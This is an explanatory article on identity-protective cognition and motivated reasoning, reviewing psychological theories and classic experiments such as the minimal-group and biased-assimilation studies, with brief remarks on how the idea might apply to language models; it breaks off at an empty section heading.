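# Identity-driven motivated reasoning in people and language models

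## What it means to reason in defense of a group

Identity-protective cognition is a tendency to judge evidence by whether it helps or hurts the position of one's group. Psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars study it mostly in US party politics, where supporters of the two parties disagree about facts, such as whether gun laws reduce crime, as well as about values. More recently, researchers have begun to look for the same tendency in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots.

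In a hypothetical example of reasoning in defense of a group, a state raises its minimum wage and an economist studies the effects. The economist finds that the number of jobs held steady compared with a neighboring state that left its minimum wage alone, but low-paid workers reported in a survey that they were working fewer hours. Dana, whose party passed the increase, finds the job comparison convincing but notices that the survey covered only 400 people, who had to recall their hours from memory. Carl, whose party opposed the increase, trusts the survey because he thinks workers know their own hours best, but he notices that the neighboring state was in a slump at the time, so keeping pace with it proves little. Both flaws are real, neither reader is lying, and both would be surprised to be called biased.

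Dana's party is part of how she thinks of herself. Psychologists use the term social identity for the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. The party Dana belongs to is her in-group, and Carl's is an out-group. For Dana, the jobs result is concordant evidence, meaning that it supports the position associated with her group, and the hours result is discordant evidence, meaning that it contradicts that position. For Carl, it is the other way round. If Dana noticed the survey's weakness because she wanted her party to be proved right, she was engaged in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by a goal other than, or in addition to, reaching the truth. But she may have read a dozen earlier studies that gave her sound reasons to doubt the hours result, or she may distrust all surveys that rely on memory. Someone who sees only her verdict can't tell whether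 her reasoning was motivated.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most later work starts from a distinction in Kunda's (1990) review of the psychological literature, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. A person with an accuracy goal aims to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, while a person with a directional goal aims to reach a particular one. Kunda was trying to resolve a debate that had stalled after critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives, since people might draw flattering conclusions because those seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda proposed that motives work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a question.

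The evidence on accuracy goals is fairly strong. People who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions. In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda reviews, this held only when people were told before seeing the information that they would have to justify themselves, which suggests that the expectation changed how they took the information in and not just how they presented themselves. But wanting to be accurate does not guarantee accuracy. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details, apparently because they were thinking harder about everything in front of them.

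Kunda argues that a directional goal biases the search for reasons. The person searches memory for beliefs that would support the desired conclusion, finds some, and feels that the conclusion follows. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. The person does not notice that the search was biased, or that they would have found different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested this by leading some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asking them for memories of past behavior. Those who had learned to value introversion recalled more memories of introverted behavior, and recalled them faster.

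Kunda wrote that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", and the same line of research shows this limit. When experimenters selected known extraverts and introverts, both groups shifted their self-descriptions toward the favored trait, but the extraverts still described themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. People need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot build one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Dana could discount the hours result because the survey had a weakness. She would have found that much harder to justify if the economist had taken the hours from complete payroll records. Kunda's account therefore predicts more bias when evidence is ambiguous than when it is overwhelming.

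Kunda thought someone could have both goals at once, and cites an experiment in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as people who wanted an accurate picture would. They also liked that person better. Some researchers treat the two goals as opposite ends of a single scale, so that more of one means less of the other. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, find it more convincing to keep them separate, since people often hold several goals together, even contradictory ones. On that view, showing that Dana cares about the truth doesn't show that she is free of bias.

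### Social identity and the minimal-group experiments

Much of Kunda's evidence concerns what people want to believe about themselves. Social identity theory explains why they would want anything on behalf of a group. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) assume that people try to think well of themselves and that part of their self-image comes from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. They also assume that these categories have good or bad reputations, and that a group's reputation depends on how it compares with other groups. People therefore have a motive to see the in-group come out ahead of some relevant out-group. When it does not, they will try to leave the group or improve its position. For this motive to operate, the person must have absorbed the membership into their self-image, and the situation must allow a comparison,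 on something that matters, with a group that seems worth comparing with.

Tajfel and Turner meant to supplement an older theory, associated with Muzafer Sherif, in which groups become hostile because they compete for scarce resources. They agreed that real competition causes hostility but argued that hostility can arise without it. Their main evidence was a set of experiments that removed nearly all the usual features of a group.

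*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports the original version of the experiment, in which the participants were 14 and 15 years old. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes the procedure. The participants guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each of them privately which group they were in, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. The assignment was actually random, and nobody knew who else was in which group. Each participant then used a series of tables to choose how to split money between two other people, identified only by code number and group. Participants never awarded money to themselves.

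The tables let the experimenters separate strategies that usually coincide. Suppose one option gives 12 points to a member of the in-group and 11 to a member of the out-group, and another gives 8 and 2. The first gives both recipients more, but the second gives the in-group a larger lead. Participants consistently favored their own group, and Tajfel and Turner report that the size of the lead mattered more to them than the in-group's absolute profit. They gave up money for their own group to widen its lead. Fairness also influenced their choices, so they favored the in-group but didn't discriminate as much as they could have. The favoritism persisted when Billig and Tajfel told participants that the groups were random, which rules out the explanation that participants were just being kind to others who shared their taste in painting.

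Critics objected that the experimenters had hinted at the behavior they wanted by mentioning groups at all. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions revealed no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. They also argued that the objection does not explain why a hint about groups would prompt rivalry when it could as easily have prompted an even split. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the explanation lies in local culture. A newer criticism, in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, is that the tables prevented people from basing their choices on merit, need or past dealings, as they would outside a laboratory. This criticism concerns how well the finding applies to ordinary life more than whether it is real. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism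 across 20 countries*, found the effect in every country they studied, though it was much weaker in some than in others.

These experiments measured how people share rewards, not how they weigh evidence. A participant who chose 8 and 2 over 12 and 11 was not asked about any fact and made no mistake about one. The results make it plausible that group membership alone can make people want their group to be ahead, and that wish could serve as a directional goal. The experiments did not test whether the wish also affects how someone reads, for example, a study of the minimum wage. The same caution applies to later experiments in which researchers formed minimal groups of AI agents.

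### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition is a form of the motivated reasoning Kunda described. Its goal is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they value.

In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) used this idea to explain why white men in US surveys report less fear of many dangers, from pollution to handguns, than women and minorities do. In a study of 1,800 people, the researchers found that race and gender made a difference only in combination with a person's cultural outlook. The white men who were unusually unafraid were those with hierarchical and individualistic values. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that these men were dismissing warnings about activities that mattered to their place in society. A survey like this can show that beliefs about risk correlate with group values, but not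 that people formed those beliefs to serve a goal.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, later gave a more precise account. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) argues that people unconsciously pursue the goal of forming beliefs that maintain their standing in a group with shared values. They do this only when a position on some fact has become a sign of group membership. Dana's identity is at stake in a study of the minimum wage only if the people around her treat opinions on the minimum wage as a sign of whose side one is on. Few ordinary citizens define themselves by ideology, according to *Key Insight*, an essay from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. Researchers use party and ideology as a rough stand-in for the smaller circles whose good opinion people depend on. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan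 (2013) argues that keeping that good opinion can matter more to a person than being right about the climate.

The literature doesn't define this phenomenon consistently. The *Key Insight* essay defines it as a pattern in which people credit or discredit evidence in ways that support the position that prevails in their group. Kahan's 2016 account defines it by its goal. Experimenters can observe the pattern, but they have to infer the goal, and the pattern can have other causes, such as Dana's dozen earlier studies. Much of the dispute over identity-protective cognition is about whether that inference is justified.

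### Bayes' rule as the standard

To call a reading of evidence biased, one needs an idea of what an unbiased reading would be. Kahan uses Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a belief should change with new evidence. In its odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express a person's prior belief, which is how probable they thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence. Odds of 0.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 33 percent. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 3 counts moderately in favor of the claim, a ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on it, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The posterior odds express how probable the person ought to think the claim is after seeing the evidence.

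Kahan imagines readers of a study indicating that humans are the main cause of climate change. Daphne, a Democrat, and Rita, a Republican, agree that the study deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne's odds go from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, raising her probability from 33 to 60 percent. Rita's go from 0.01 to 1 to 0.03 to 1, raising hers from about 1 percent to about 3. Only Daphne has changed her mind, and the gap between them has grown from 32 percentage points to 57. Yet neither has shown any bias, since both multiplied their odds by the same number. Ron, another Republican, had already read the study and taken it into account, so he is right to give it a ratio of 1 and leave his odds unchanged.

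Neither a refusal to change one's mind nor a widening disagreement is enough to establish motivated reasoning. It depends on how a person arrives at the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule specifies how to use that ratio but not how to derive it. Kahan adds that a truth-seeking reader must derive it from criteria independent of their existing beliefs and allegiances, such as the size of the survey or the quality of the comparison state. An identity-protective reader derives it from how crediting the evidence would affect their fit with the group. Suppose Dana gives the jobs result a ratio of 3 in favor of her party's policy and the hours result a ratio of 1. Those ratios alone don't show bias. She is biased if she would have found the survey sound and the comparison weak had the same methods produced the opposite results.

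### Confirmation bias, wishful thinking and conformity

Confirmation bias is the concept closest to identity-driven motivated reasoning. It leads people to weigh new evidence by how well it fits their existing beliefs, whether or not a group is involved. Kahan gives the example of a man who is convinced that humans are not changing the climate. When he learns that the National Academy of Sciences disagrees, he concludes that its members can't know much about the subject and gives their report no weight. If his prior belief alone determines the likelihood ratio he assigns to new evidence, no evidence will ever correct him. If he also uses sound criteria, he will eventually get to the truth, but more slowly.

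The two biases are easy to confuse because group loyalty may have shaped a person's prior beliefs. In that case loyalty causes both the prior beliefs and the skewed weighing of evidence, but the prior beliefs look like the cause of the skew. Kahan describes two situations in which the biases should be distinguishable. On an unfamiliar subject such as nanotechnology, people have no settled belief to confirm, but they may still sense which answer suits their side. And if new information changes what a conclusion would mean for the group, an identity-protective reader should reassess the evidence, whereas someone who is only confirming a prior belief should not.

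Wishful thinking has a directional goal, but that goal is not to defend a group. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for the health and starts looking for holes in the research, because the finding would spoil a daily pleasure. They add that being a coffee drinker may itself be part of someone's self-image, and suggest treating relevance to the self as a matter of degree. But self-image is broader than social identity, and a coffee drinker who accepts the finding does not break with any group.

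Conformity means going along with the people around you. Suppose a new employee's notes rank one supplier's bid highest, but she votes for another after hearing six colleagues praise it. She may want to avoid friction, or she may reason, perhaps sensibly, that six experienced people probably know something she doesn't. Either way, she hasn't changed how she reads the bids themselves. Identity-protective cognition does change how a person reads the evidence, and it needs no audience, so Dana can do it alone at her kitchen table.

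### Language models

The Bayesian standard applies to language models as well as to people, because anyone can give a model the minimum-wage study and ask how much weight each result deserves. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to what people wrote. Human raters, or another AI model working from written guidelines, then compare or score its answers, and the developers adjust the numbers again to make highly rated answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the rater. The instructions given to the finished model can include a persona, which is an assigned identity such as "you are a lifelong Republican from Ohio". A model without a persona has no assigned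 party, but most of the people who wrote its training text had loyalties of their own, as did most of those who rated its answers.

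## Why people might protect a group identity at the cost of accuracy

Dana lives in the state and wants its policies to succeed, so she would presumably like to know if the minimum-wage increase is putting people out of work. Yet she reads a study in a way that makes her less likely to find out. Kahan's explanation is that she has less to gain from being right, and more to lose from disagreeing with her friends, than she might suppose.

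### The incentive argument

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, make the argument while introducing an experiment on how people read a table of gun-control data. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Some factual claims become badges of membership in a group.
2. One citizen's belief about such a claim has almost no effect on policy, or on the risks that citizen faces.
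3. Dissenting from the group can cost a person friends, standing or work.
4. People respond to these incentives, mostly without being aware of it.
5. So, on these claims, people conform their reading of the evidence to the group's position.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the incentives could be. Suppose that the right minimum-wage policy is worth $100,000 to Dana, and that her opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding which policy the state adopts. Her expected gain from being right is $100,000 divided by ten million, or one cent. Suppose also that disagreeing with her party carries a 5% chance of ending relationships worth $2,000 to her. Her expected loss from dissent is then $100, ten thousand times as much. Reading the evidence her party's way would be instrumentally rational (it serves her ends) but epistemically irrational (it makes her beliefs less responsive to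 the evidence).

If everyone does the same, the state may keep a harmful policy that Dana, Carl and all their friends would be better off without. Kahan and his coauthors call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal on a shared pasture and together the herders ruin it. Dana could understand this and still have no reason to behave differently, because changing her own mind would not change the policy and would put her friendships at risk. The philosopher Daniel Williams describes a similar "tragedy of the epistemic commons" and concludes that fact-checking and persuasion alone cannot solve it, because they don't change people's incentives.

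### Which facts become badges

Kahan and colleagues hold that very few facts become badges of group identity. The US public does not split into camps over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, whether governments should provide fire services, or whether a common currency is more efficient than barter. One citizen's opinion about fire services has no more influence on policy than one citizen's opinion about the climate. If people went wrong simply because their opinions have no consequences, they should go wrong about both. Kahan suggests the difference is that opinions about the climate have become badges.

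Badges are rare among all the facts that anyone could investigate, because most have nothing to do with politics, but they seem common among facts that bear on current political disputes. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) lists differences between party supporters over the state of the economy, the effects of immigration, climate change and electoral fraud. An American partisan's beliefs about abortion predict their beliefs about the effects of minimum-wage laws, although the two subjects have no obvious logical connection. But most citizens pay little attention to politics, and their answers to many questions differ surprisingly little by party. The incentive argument probably applies best to the minority who follow politics closely.

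The claim that groups disagree about badges is circular if researchers identify badges only by that disagreement. They need an independent measure, such as what people expect their friends to think of someone who takes each side, and they need to collect it before anyone sees the evidence.

### Cultural worldviews

The argument also depends on which groups people are loyal to. Political party is the most familiar example, but much of Kahan's work uses cultural worldviews, which are general preferences about how to organize society. He and his colleagues measure them with questionnaires on two scales adapted from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

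The first scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People at the hierarchical end think authority and resources should depend on social rank, while egalitarians want to reduce differences of rank. The second scale runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, while communitarians think the community should secure its members' welfare and may restrict their choices for that purpose. A person can hold any combination of positions on the two scales.

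Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians take opposite sides in most US disputes about environmental and technological risks, and in the dispute about guns. Kahan argues that individualists resist evidence that would justify restricting commerce and industry because they value both, and that egalitarians more readily believe industry is dangerous because they already suspect it of producing inequality. Hierarchical individualists lean Republican and egalitarian communitarians lean Democratic, but people with strong worldviews are not especially partisan. In the gun-control experiment, Kahan and colleagues used party and ideology rather than worldviews so that the results would be easier to compare with other research. They report that the same pattern was stronger when they used worldviews.

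But a stronger correlation with worldview is not necessarily stronger evidence of group loyalty. People know which party they support, but hardly anyone would call themselves a hierarchical individualist. Someone who values free enterprise may doubt the dangers of industry for that reason alone, without any sense of what their friends expect. Other critics have argued that worldviews explain only a small part of the variation in what people fear. Douglas herself objected that Kahan and his colleagues had based their idea of values too closely on American political disputes.

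### What being right is worth

The one-cent figure assumes that Dana cares only about herself. Suppose the right policy would also be worth $1,000 to each of ten million other residents, or $10 billion in all, and that Dana values a stranger's dollar a tenth as much as her own. The policy is then worth another $1 billion to her, and a one in ten million chance of bringing it about is worth $100, as much as dissent would cost her. So an altruistic citizen can have a substantial incentive to get the facts right. Few people make this calculation, and a tiny chance of a large public benefit may not motivate them, but the argument works only if people either ignore such chances or are quite selfish.

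The premise that errors don't harm the individual is also false for facts that guide a person's own choices. A patient who wrongly decides that antibiotics are useless may die as a result. Kahan and his coauthors apply the premise to subjects such as climate change, nuclear waste and economic stimulus, where one person's beliefs, purchases and votes don't noticeably change the danger to that person.

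### Whether dissent is costly

Kahan and colleagues write that a person who gives the wrong answer by the group's standards could lose the trust of peers, suffer stigma in the community and even miss economic opportunities. Their experiment tested how people read data, not this assumption about how peers treat dissenters. Such punishment is hard to measure because people who expect it keep their doubts to themselves, and those who speak up may be the ones with tolerant friends. A survey of open dissenters could therefore find little punishment even if fear was keeping everyone else quiet. A better study might randomly vary which opinion people hear from a new acquaintance and record whether they still want to work with that person, though this would not show how they treat old friends.

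The argument holds even if the risk is small. With the numbers invented for Dana and no altruism, the chance of losing those relationships could fall from 5% to one in 200,000 before her expected loss from dissent dropped to one cent. But if being right about policy is worth only a cent, almost any other motive is worth more, which is a difficulty for Kahan. Dana might enjoy feeling superior to Carl, which would push her further toward her party's view, or she might take pride in being the friend who gets things right, which would push her toward the truth. The arithmetic shows that the consequences for policy give people little reason to keep their political beliefs accurate, but not that fear of losing friends shapes those beliefs instead.

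### Incentives without awareness

Dana does not calculate expected values while she reads the news, and she would struggle to believe the jobs result if she knew she had accepted it to keep her friends. Any response to the incentive must therefore happen without her noticing. Behavior often changes this way, as when a person with a sore foot starts to limp without deciding to.

The most relevant evidence Williams cites about beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers gave people an incentive to argue for a conclusion. In some of them, researchers randomly assigned a side to participants who had no other stake in the question, and the participants' beliefs quickly moved toward that side. Prior beliefs cannot explain this shift, because random assignment made them similar on both sides. Participants may have just learned more arguments for the side they prepared, but that would be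 close to the biased search for reasons that Kunda described. A larger limitation is that these participants had an incentive to persuade someone, which may not affect beliefs in the same way as the prospect of a friend's disapproval.

### Why believe it and not just say it

Dana's friends can observe only what she says, not what she believes, so she could privately accept the hours result and publicly praise the policy. The Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* raises this as a problem for any theory in which beliefs signal group membership.

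People may sincerely adopt their group's beliefs because pretending is hard work. A person who privately disagrees has to remember what she is supposed to think and might give herself away, while a sincere believer can speak freely and is probably more convincing. The experiments with assigned advocates fit this explanation, since those participants could have argued their side without coming to believe it. Sincerely holding a false belief also does the believer little harm unless it guides private decisions, in which case pretending is the better strategy. Someone who scoffs at climate change among friends still has good reason to check the flood risk before buying a house on the coast. If the incentive argument is right, sincere error should be most common on subjects like nuclear waste, where people rarely have to act on their beliefs.

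Another possibility is that many people profess their group's beliefs without thinking they are true. This may be hard to notice in ordinary conversation because the word "belief" has more than one meaning. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* distinguishes between a concept of belief that reflects what a person thinks is true and one that reflects the person's social identity. A Republican who tells a pollster that the economy is terrible under a Democratic president may be expressing a belief in the second sense.

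### The identity-based model of belief

Kahan's argument weighs accuracy against a person's standing in a group. Van Bavel and Pereira, in *The partisan brain*, weigh it against several needs that a political party can satisfy. Their identity-based model of belief, with some of the terms left out, is

V = w₁ × Accuracy − (w₂ × Belonging + w₃ × Status + w₄ × Moral values + …)

V is the value a person places on holding an accurate belief, and each w is the weight of one goal for that person in that situation. The full formula includes other goals, such as the wish for certainty. Suppose, using invented values, that accuracy adds 3 to V for a lonely party activist, while belonging and status each subtract 2. V is then −1, and the activist adopts the party's belief. If the activist joins a choir and finds company there, they may no longer need the party for belonging. The belonging term would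 then drop to zero, V would rise to 1, and the activist would adopt the accurate belief.

In this model, loyalty does not always lead to error, because members who follow their party will be right when the party is right. Identity can also make accurate beliefs more valuable to scientists, jurors and investigative journalists, whose roles call for accuracy.

The model covers more cases than Kahan's argument but is harder to refute. Unless researchers measure the weights beforehand, they can explain any result by choosing suitable weights afterwards. Van Bavel and Pereira point out that holding people accountable, or paying them for correct answers, can reduce partisan bias, as the model predicts. They acknowledge that some of the bias may have been in what people said rather than what they believed.

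### Socially adaptive belief

In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams gives a broader account of the social rewards for belief. He defends the hypothesis that people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it, or to punish them for believing otherwise. His summary of the idea, Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), divides such beliefs into those that people benefit from spreading, such as flattering stories about themselves or their group, and those that signal their traits and loyalties. Kahan's argument is mainly about signaling loyalty.

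In his 2023 article, Williams focuses on beliefs that people benefit from spreading. He argues that people who identify with a party adopt its interests as their own, which motivates them to make its case as a press secretary would. He therefore predicts that partisans will favor claims that help their party gain power, whereas on Kahan's account any claim can serve as a badge, even one that does nothing for the group's reputation. Partisans do tend to judge the economy and crime in ways that reflect well on their own party. They also exaggerate the dangers that their party promises to deal with. Williams considers this exaggeration a problem for social identity theory's appeal to self-image, because believing in grave danger is unpleasant.

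A press secretary who denies obvious facts will not persuade anyone, so the theory also predicts that partisans will accept strong evidence and then argue about its meaning. Williams cites a study of Democratic and Republican voters during the Iraq war. Both groups came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed about whether that number was high or low and why nobody had found the weapons.

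Williams admits that the press-secretary theory fits badly with the finding that partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side, since a good advocate would want to know what opponents are going to say. He also concedes that explanations without motives can account for most of the individual experiments. He favors the press-secretary theory because it explains many findings at once, including similar biases among sports fans and in ethnic conflicts, while the alternatives need a separate explanation for each. That is a reasonable way to choose between theories, but an experiment in which they predict different results would be more decisive.

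### Rational irrationality

The economist Bryan Caplan agrees with Kahan that political errors do the individual almost no harm, but his theory does not require anyone to punish dissent. In *The myth of the rational voter*, Caplan (2007) argues that voters put psychological well-being ahead of material well-being because one vote is so unlikely to change an election that false beliefs do the voter no material harm. He calls this rational irrationality. The Independent Institute illustrates it with tariffs and other protections against foreign competition. A voter may favor them, against the advice of most economists, because they fit a worldview that makes him feel good about himself.

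Much of Caplan's evidence is that the general public, compared with economists, underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners. Kahan's argument does not explain such errors when most people share them, because a belief that nearly everyone holds cannot mark anyone as a member of a particular group. Caplan's argument does explain them, but the disagreement between Dana and Carl is harder to explain his way. There would have to be a reason why the same conclusion comforts one and not the other, and the obvious reason is that they support different parties. Caplan's argument also does not easily explain why people hold frightening beliefs, unless they find some satisfaction in alarm.

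### Motivated reasoning as a by-product

Evolution may have favored motivated reasoning because it was useful, or may have produced it only as a by-product. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown in the mind from those that arise when the mind is working normally. They argue that a few of the second kind, such as an inflated view of oneself, are adaptive in themselves. If motivated reasoning is a by-product, it also arises when the mind is working normally but is not adaptive in itself.

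Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that reinforcement learning could cause motivated reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. This works well for choosing where to walk. It would be fatal if applied to vision, because seeing a lion is unpleasant and the brain would learn not to see lions. But finding things out also involves actions. People who suspect they are behind on their taxes put off opening the budgeting program because opening it feels bad. Thinking about politics involves many actions of this kind, such as choosing which source to check and how long to dwell on an awkward fact. If the brain partly learns these by reward, it will drift toward pleasant conclusions even though nothing selected for that result. This is speculation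 about how the brain is organized, and the essay reports no experiment.

*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more directly against the social explanation. It describes its author playing a computer game late in the evening and finding reasons not to go to bed, with nobody else to impress. It adds that people make excuses even when an apology would clearly do more for their reputation. The post proposes that a short-sighted planning process in the brain has learned to feed excuses to a newer process that plans further ahead. One reader replied that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket although this brings no obvious short-term reward, unless the belief itself counts as one. Another thought that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because any mind that searches for thoughts that seem good will tend to avoid unpleasant ones.

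The late-night gamer is a good counterexample to the claim that all motivated reasoning is social, but not to Kahan's incentive argument, which concerns only beliefs that mark group membership and includes no claim about how the tendency evolved. Learning by reward could even be the unconscious mechanism that the argument requires. Dana's friends may have agreed warmly when she found a flaw in a discordant study and responded coldly when she defended one. After enough of these conversations, she would look harder for flaws in discordant studies without ever having weighed friendship against being right. Developers also train language models partly by reward, so this mechanism, unlike the fear of losing friends, could in principle operate in a model too.

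## Experiments on how group membership changes the reading of evidence

Dana's reading of the minimum-wage study is biased if she would have judged the same methods differently had they produced the opposite results. Researchers can't test this on Dana alone, because reading the study once would affect how she judged it a second time. They instead compare the average judgments of groups of people, keeping the evidence the same but varying what it implies for the reader's side. They have done this with films, scientific studies and policy proposals. The best-known experiments all come from the United States.

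### Watching the same film

In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough football game. Princeton's star player suffered a broken nose and a Dartmouth player suffered a broken leg, and each campus newspaper put most of the blame on the other college. A week later, Hastorf and Cantril surveyed 163 Dartmouth students and 161 Princeton students for *They Saw a Game* (1954). Of the Princeton students, 86% said that Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36% of the Dartmouth students agreed, and most of the others said that both teams had started it. Having friends on the team made no difference to the answers, so attending the college may have been enough to influence them.

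Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 students at Dartmouth and 49 at Princeton, who marked each rule violation they saw. Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 violations by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students counted 4.3. A Dartmouth alumnus who watched the same film could not find the fouls he had heard about, so he assumed that part of the film had been cut and sent a telegram asking for it.

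The two groups counted almost the same number of fouls by the Princeton team, with averages of 4.2 and 4.4, so the Princeton students were probably not just stricter about the rules in general. But the agreement also doesn't quite fit an explanation based on loyalty, since loyal Dartmouth students should have counted more Princeton fouls than Princeton's own students did. Nobody counted the fouls independently, so it is hard to know which group was less accurate. The referees had penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to what the Princeton students saw.

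The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not randomly assign students to a college. The Princeton students also watched the film about a month later than the Dartmouth students, so they had more time to hear that Dartmouth had played dirty. They may have found more fouls because they expected more, and an expectation can direct a viewer's attention even when the viewer has no wish to defend a team.

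In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues avoided having to assign loyalties to viewers by varying what they told them about a protest. About 200 people watched the same video of a demonstration. The researchers told half of them that the protesters were opposing abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that the protesters were outside a military recruitment center, opposing the policy that then barred openly gay people from serving. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the viewers acted as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building.

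Among viewers who heard the same story about the protest, those with opposing cultural worldviews disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. Viewers who shared a worldview also disagreed if they had heard different stories. The stories were assigned at random, so differences in background can't explain the second disagreement.

The difference in what viewers reported could still come from expectations. A viewer may believe, perhaps from news reports, that people who protest outside abortion clinics often block the door, and interpret an ambiguous movement accordingly. Viewers were also acting as jurors, so some may have decided who should win the case and then reported whatever facts would justify that verdict, without having seen anything different.

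### Rating the same study

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper tested whether people judge a written study by its conclusion, even when the study spells out its methods. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each participant read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

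Participants rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Lord and his coauthors called this biased assimilation. They also reported attitude polarization, in which the same mixed evidence drives two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

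Later research supports the first effect much better than the second. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters rated the study that agreed with their view 3.2 points above the other, compared with 3.1 in the original. Opponents rated the study that agreed with theirs 2.8 points higher, compared with 1.8. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation when people read essays on two controversial issues.

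Lord and his coauthors based their evidence for polarization on asking people how much their views had changed, which people may not judge accurately. Someone who has just written a paragraph defending an old opinion may feel more strongly about it and report a change, yet answer a question about the death penalty the same way as before. Other researchers have asked the same question before and after the reading and calculated the change themselves. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that used this method has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that polarization does happen to some people, but not often. They also pointed out that some apparent cases are people who started out neutral and settled on a moderate position, rather than moderates who became extreme.

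A second problem is that everyone in the original experiment read one study on each side. Without a comparison group, the experiment could not show how either study affected beliefs. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found deterrence raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Both groups moved toward the evidence, even when it was presumably unwelcome. But liberals' support for the death penalty hardly changed, so people may accept an unwelcome fact without changing their policy preference.

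Guess and Coppock also ran an experiment on the minimum wage, the issue that divides Dana and Carl. Videos arguing against a higher minimum wage lowered the wage that Democrats preferred by about $1.40 an hour, and videos arguing for one raised the wage that Republicans preferred by about 80 cents. These figures adjust for participants' earlier answers. Without that adjustment, the effect on Republicans is close to zero. In a third experiment, on gun control, the information had little effect on anyone. None of the three experiments produced convincing evidence that people who see an argument against their view move further away from that argument.

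People can rate evidence unfairly and still update their beliefs sensibly. A supporter of the death penalty can rate a study that contradicts their view as weaker than it is, yet still become slightly less sure that executions deter murder. The bias would then slow their learning without stopping it.

Lord and his coauthors selected participants for their beliefs about the death penalty and did not vary anyone's group membership. A person who is confident that executions deter murder may be suspicious of a study that finds otherwise, whatever their friends think. The experiment can't distinguish this suspicion from identity-protective cognition, which is bias on behalf of a group.

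### Reading the same policy under another party's name

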